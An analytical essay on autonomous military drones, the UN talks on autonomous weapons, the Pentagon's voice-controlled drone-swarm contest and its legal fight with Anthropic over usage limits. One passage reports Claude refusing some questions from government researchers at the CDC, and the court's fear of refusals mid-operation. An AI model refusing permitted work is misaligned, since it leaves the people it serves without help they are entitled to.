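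Where military vehicles are rarer, a larger share of the vehicles that software identifies as military will be civilian. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software correctly recognizes 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. Near the front, where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles might be military, it would pick out 855 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones. On a road far behind the front, with 20 military vehicles in every 1,000, it would pick out 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so about half of its identifications would be wrong. The effect is worst on this kind of road, which Beskrestnov thinks a V2U could patrol.

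A person who picks the target can use knowledge that the software lacks, for example that a column of trucks belongs to an aid agency. But operators make mistakes, and Savanevskyi claims that good recognition software already outperforms people. Kramer reports an argument that AI should be compulsory in future weapons, because ordinary shells and bombs fall without any check on what they will hit. An autonomous drone may be safer than an unguided shell and still more dangerous than a drone with an attentive pilot.

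Both sides of this debate could be right about different missions. Militaries may keep operators longest where friendly troops or civilians are nearby and the link still works, and replace them with software first on long flights through heavy jamming. But the software is also likely to encounter the most civilians on long flights behind enemy lines.

### Why an army has less reason to wait

An army can lose soldiers and territory by delaying a working weapon, whereas a robotaxi company that delays a launch loses revenue and perhaps the market in a city. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine did not, because software reacts in microseconds while human control takes minutes or longer. He sells AI drones, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but his account of the pressure fits what both armies have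 done.

Much of the harm from mistakes also falls on people whom the army may not count. Suppose a force sends 100 drones at enemy vehicles under heavy jamming. If pilots fly the drones, 20 hit their targets. If the drones are autonomous, 50 hit their targets, but one hits a position held by friendly troops and four hit civilians. Autonomy therefore adds 30 hits and 5 mistakes. A commander who weighs all mistakes equally should use the autonomous drones unless each mistake does more harm than 6 hits do good. A commander who ignores the civilians will use them unless the one friendly-fire strike outweighs all 30 extra hits.

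A mistaken strike by either side inside Ukraine, including the occupied regions, will often kill Ukrainians. Ukraine's government therefore has a stronger reason than Russia's to take civilian harm into account, while Russia mainly bears the risk to its own troops.

California's regulator removed Waymo's cars from freeways within a week of the incidents near San Francisco, but no one has similar power over an army's drones. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, but enforcement usually comes years later, if at all. Two armies at war also come close to the extreme enmity that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out.

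Rivalry is more clearly linked to risk here than in most of the robotaxi cases, because developers cite the enemy's jamming and AI as reasons for their choices. Other motives also favor autonomy, since autonomous drones need fewer trained pilots and expose fewer of them to attack. Jamming gives Russia a reason to remove the radio link, but it doesn't explain why Russia would test the resulting drone on a gas station.

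### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition excludes remotely controlled drones, as well as drones like the Lupynis if a person picks the target.

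On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a report with elements for a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to start negotiations based on these elements, with a deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to draft rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, also proposed starting negotiations.

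The conference ended early on November 21 with a weaker result. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that member states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries had supported binding rules, but Russia, Israel and the United States, which is buying software for drone swarms, opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections also forced some formal meetings to be canceled.

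Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a binding agreement, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is consistent with its tests in Crimea, because a country can want a rule that restrains both sides and still refuse to hold back alone, much like the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which would both prefer to slow down together.

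Those firms also need to see what each other is doing, which would be difficult under a treaty on autonomous drones. A drone that waits for a person to pick the target may carry nearly the same camera and computer as one that picks its own, and a software update could turn one into the other. Examining captured drones is a crude form of inspection, possible only in wartime and after someone has used them.

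Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should consider negotiating outside the convention so that no single country could veto the text. More than 100 governments might then agree on binding rules quickly, but Russia and the United States would be free to stay out.

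## The Pentagon's contest for drone-swarm software

While the United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, its military was looking for software that would let one person direct many drones by talking to them. The military launched a contest for that software in January 2026. Within weeks, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was threatening the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of its models. Emil Michael, who headed the contest's lead sponsor, wrote the memo the government used to justify punishing Anthropic.

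### What the Pentagon asked for

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, is sponsoring the contest with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy, according to its *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The sponsors offered up to $100 million, expected to make several awards and gave companies twelve days to enter. The contest is a series of increasingly difficult sprints. A company that fails one is eliminated, and nobody can join after the first. Michael promised successful companies immediate follow-on contracts.

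The software, which the sponsors call an orchestrator, has to work with any maker's vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. The sponsors want any service member to be able to give orders in plain English, without a trained pilot for each drone, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). NextGen Defense adds that the software must combine data from the whole fleet and stay within limits the operator sets.

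### From a spoken order to a flying drone

All such software has to do roughly the same jobs, though the sponsors' announcement doesn't include a design. A commander might say, "Search the east bank with ten drones until two o'clock, and stay north of the road."

| Step | What the software does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns speech into text | Correct a misheard word |
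| Interpretation | Turns the text into a task with an area, a number of drones, an end time and a boundary | Confirm or reject the task |
| Planning | Chooses the drones and gives each a route | Change or approve the plan on a map |
| Flight | Guides the drones and collects what their sensors detect | Recall any drone that still has a radio link |
| Attack | Directs a drone at a target | Approve each target, or approve a type of target in advance |

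Language models are best suited to the first two steps, but they make mistakes. Several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that it would be critical to use generative AI only for translating orders and to keep humans involved (DroneDJ, 2026). If a commander gives 200 orders a day and the software misinterprets 1% of them, two orders a day will be wrong. If reading each order back catches 90% of the errors, one wrong order still gets through every five days. That order could do serious damage even if the language model never controls a drone, because the planning software would still carry it out, for example by sending drones south of a road instead of north.

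Approving attacks becomes harder as the number of drones grows. If 40 drones each send back one possible target within ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each picture, the reviews take 20 minutes. The commander could add a second reviewer, have the pictures judged twice as fast or let some targets go. She could also approve every vehicle of a certain type in advance, but then the software would choose the individual targets.

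The head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, said in the announcement that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. A person could understand an attack without having approved it, and it is unclear from the announcement whether a person must approve each target.

### The entrants and the missing result

The News International's *SpaceX enters Pentagon contest for AI-powered autonomous drone swarms*, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are among a small group of companies the Pentagon selected for the contest. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the two companies are working on the whole project, whose five phases end with attacks on targets. OpenAI supplies only the voice translation, as part of Applied Intuition's entry.

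The full list of entrants is not public, and these reports don't establish whether Anthropic applied. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that the full terms are also undisclosed and that swarming remains largely unproven in combat. The contest was due to last six months, but the sponsors don't appear to have announced a winner by late November. In September, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported the winners of a separate contest, through which the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones.

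### The two limits Anthropic kept

The best account of the dispute with Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputes the main events.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see how the military used Claude.

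In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin points out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security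 and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

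### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges considered one company's financial losses less serious than court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

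The final rulings also differed:

| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Was the designation lawful? | No, and the government had punished Anthropic for its speech | Yes |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department |

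According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

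On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 18, the government opposed the request, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20.

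That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. An orchestrator is a form of battlefield management, so such a ban would keep Claude out of the contest's software altogether. But the restrictions in the court record are narrower, and Michael may have been describing terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

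### Who should decide

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the department had reason to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond.

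The appeals court also worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, partly because it had refused to answer some questions from government researchers. Lin's order describes such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But Anthropic still trains each new version, so the department has to test whether a replacement will do what it needs.

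Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its warning that weapons based on them would endanger both American troops and civilians. This argument doesn't depend on the company having better moral judgment than the government, because a lawful weapon can still work badly. Lin's account of the negotiations gives no error rates, though, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how unreliable Claude would be.

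The surveillance limit depends less on reliability. Anthropic also argued that AI can be used to monitor Americans in ways existing law didn't anticipate, and it wanted its contract to be stricter than the law on that point. That is harder to reconcile with the government's view that elected officials should set the limits.

### What the other suppliers accepted

By May 1, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, Harris and Cho report. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, those contracts contain the "any lawful use" clause, which doesn't rule out additional safeguards. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It had reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was criticizing a rival that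 had just gained from his company's exclusion, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the safeguards do.

The public evidence on each supplier is limited:

| Supplier | Sign of looser limits | Sign of remaining limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Offered to drop most of its restrictions | Kept two and lost Pentagon business |
| OpenAI | Accepted looser terms on GenAI.mil, according to The Decoder | A reported safety layer, and a voice-only role in the drone contest |
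| xAI | Works on the whole drone project with SpaceX | None reported |
| Google | Agreed to supply classified systems | Unclear |

None of this shows that a rival copied Anthropic's limits. OpenAI's narrow role in the drone contest resembles those limits, but entries closed a month before the government punished Anthropic. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but in a personal capacity.

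Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, signed a 2015 open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Like Ukraine's government, he may still favor a ban that binds everyone, so his companies' part in the contest doesn't necessarily mean that rivalry changed his mind.

### How much the buyer's alternatives matter

A buyer's threat to leave is stronger when its alternatives are better. Let V be the value to the military of a supplier's model without limits, r the value it loses because of the limits, W the value of a rival's unrestricted model, and s the cost of switching. The military gains by switching if W − s is greater than V − r, which means

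r > V − W + s.

Suppose the current supplier's model would be worth 100 to the military without limits on its use (V), the rival's model is worth 90 (W), and switching costs are 15 (s). The military gains by switching only if the limits reduce the value of the current model by more than 25. If the rival's model improves to 98 and switching costs fall to 5, the threshold drops to 7. To keep the contract, the supplier then has to offer looser terms, even if its model is still the best.

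The Pentagon's behavior suggests that its alternatives to Claude were good but not perfect. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and allowed six months to replace it. According to CNBC, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The government also continued to discuss working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws.

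Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth up to about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the gap is large enough to show that the government was doing more than switching vendors. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but she objected to punishing Anthropic beyond that.

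This case therefore only partly supports the claim that a buyer with alternatives weakens a supplier's safety limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions while negotiating with a buyer that had other options, although it is unclear from the order whether those options were the reason. It then kept the last two restrictions despite a threat much larger than losing a contract. It was able to do so because it had many other customers. Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small company that sold only to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

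The availability of other suppliers affected what the military could do more than it affected Anthropic's own terms. Once other companies had signed, the military could use AI in a weapon even if Anthropic refused to let it use Claude. Other suppliers also saw the consequences of refusing, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Congress could remove the advantage of switching suppliers by writing either limit into law, because an "any lawful use" clause would then no longer allow the prohibited use, whichever company supplied the model.
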